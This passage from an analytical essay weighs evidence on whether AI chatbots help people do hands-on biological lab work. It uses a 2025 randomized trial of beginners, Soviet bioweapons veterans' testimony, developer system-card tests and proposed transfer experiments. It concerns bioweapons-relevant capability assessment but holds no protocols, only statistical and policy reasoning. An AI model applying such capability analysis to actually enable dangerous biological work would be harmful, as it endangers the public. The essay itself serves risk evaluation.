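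The model's estimate of the gain for the whole core sequence is only 1.32-fold. If a 1.4-fold gain applied independently to each of the three core tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise almost threefold. Gains at single steps don't necessarily multiply, because the people who benefit at one step may be those who would have passed the next one anyway.

The trial's failure to detect an effect of AI is weak evidence against AI doubling the odds of success and stronger evidence against AI tripling them. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, so it would have missed one 64% of the time. If AI had no effect, the trial would have detected none at least 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.5 in favor of no effect over a doubling, and a reader who thought the two equally likely should now put about 60% on no effect.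 The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so the ratio in that comparison is about 3.5, and a reader who started at even odds should put about 78% on no effect.

### Why the trial doesn't settle the veterans' case

About 94% of the participants failed to complete the core sequence, although all of them had the internet and half also had some of the best AI models then available. Veterans and their interviewers could cite this result in their support, but the participants had only 156 hours of practice, while the staff of Vector had five years. Beginners would be expected to fail in that time whether the remaining barrier takes six months to overcome or ten years.

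The cell-growing result, by contrast, counts against the stronger claim that hands-on skill passes only between people who work side by side. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be difficult, because beginners usually learn from a mentor how to keep a culture clean and judge its health by eye. More than half of the internet-only group managed it without a mentor. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Like Collins's physicists, they could learn by watching, but they didn't need the expert in the room.

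The trial tested little of what veterans found hardest. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately without joining them into one process. They didn't have to scale anything up, move it to another site, coordinate a team or hide from the police. Even if every participant had succeeded, the veterans' accounts of trouble at those stages would be just as believable.

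The participants were also beginners, whereas the veterans were trained scientists. Beginners may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The models often gave wrong answers in the DNA assembly task. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of those with access never sent it a picture. An experienced biologist might have got much more out of the same models, or might have needed them less.

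One of the study's funders, like a paid witness, may have had a motive to favour one answer. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI developers, who would benefit from a finding that their products add little danger, and it had a representative on the advisory board. But the researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from, so a funder would have found it hard to influence the result. Luca Righetti, one of the two senior authors, had earlier interviewed Ben Ouagrham-Gormley for Hear This Idea, so he knew her argument well. The trial tests a part of it that she had not tested herself.

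The forecasters expected 12% of the internet-only group to finish, almost twice as many as did. Like the Russian veteran who first called the work easy, people who know a subject can overestimate how many beginners will complete the whole job. Yet the researchers also underestimated how many would learn to grow cells. Experts erred in both directions within one study, which is a reason to be careful with veterans' forecasts, whether alarming or reassuring.

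### Skilled users and newer models

There is little laboratory evidence beyond this trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study with about ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done such work. Its introduction states that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. That is close to the veterans' view, but the researchers started from that premise, and a pilot this small could not confirm it.

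No published laboratory trial seems to have tested beginners with models from 2026. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a fair measure of what chatbots did for beginners in the summer of 2025, but it is becoming outdated as new models are released. Participants received two new models before the trial ended.

There is even less evidence about experts. The METR researcher who helped run the trial writes that studies of expert teams would be substantially harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define. This gap is serious because the veterans' testimony is mostly about expert teams.

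Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document reporting the developer's tests of the model, describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a biological task. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but the graders judged none of the plans fully viable. OpenAI's figures favor AI over experts less consistently than the virology scores suggest. On a test about correcting laboratory protocols, its GPT-5.3-Codex model scored 43.8%, below the experts' 54%.

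These results fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's concession that AI may help experts more than beginners. But they are about planning, and the veterans said their worst problems began when they tried to make something. A developer that admits its model helps experts with dangerous work invites regulation, which makes the admission more credible. But the admission also advertises the model's ability, much as Patrick's doubts about amateurs advertised his own expertise.

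OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio used GPT-5 to improve a routine, harmless laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments, and OpenAI reports that the model came up with something new. The Stepnogorsk staff spent three years learning from each experiment what to try next, so this result is relevant to a delay that better documents would not have removed. But OpenAI is reporting on its own model, and improving one procedure in a working laboratory is a much smaller job than getting a whole process to run in a new plant.

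### The results that would matter most

Repeating the Stepnogorsk transfer with a harmless product would test the testimony better than another trial with beginners. A company that makes vaccines or food cultures could send the same process to many sites that had never run it. Some sites would get only the documents, others would get the documents and a current AI system, and the rest would get a visit from the original team.

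The veterans' accounts would lose most of their relevance to transfers if the sites with AI succeeded about as quickly as the visited ones, and much sooner than those with only documents. Later teams would still need people, equipment and time, but they could largely avoid the long delays that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes to missing know-how. The testimony would be best supported if the sites with AI started faster but then stalled for as long as the sites with only documents, while the visited sites moved ahead.

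The company could also forbid some sites to discuss their problems with one another, which would imitate one effect of secrecy. If AI helped these sites catch up with the others, the veterans' complaints about restrictions on communication between institutes would be a poorer guide to future programs.

Such tests need to be large enough that finding no effect is informative. At the success rates Hong and colleagues saw, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. A METR researcher would like to see new trials every six months because the models change so fast.

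Even a large effect in the laboratory would not mean an equally large increase in danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful, forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely.
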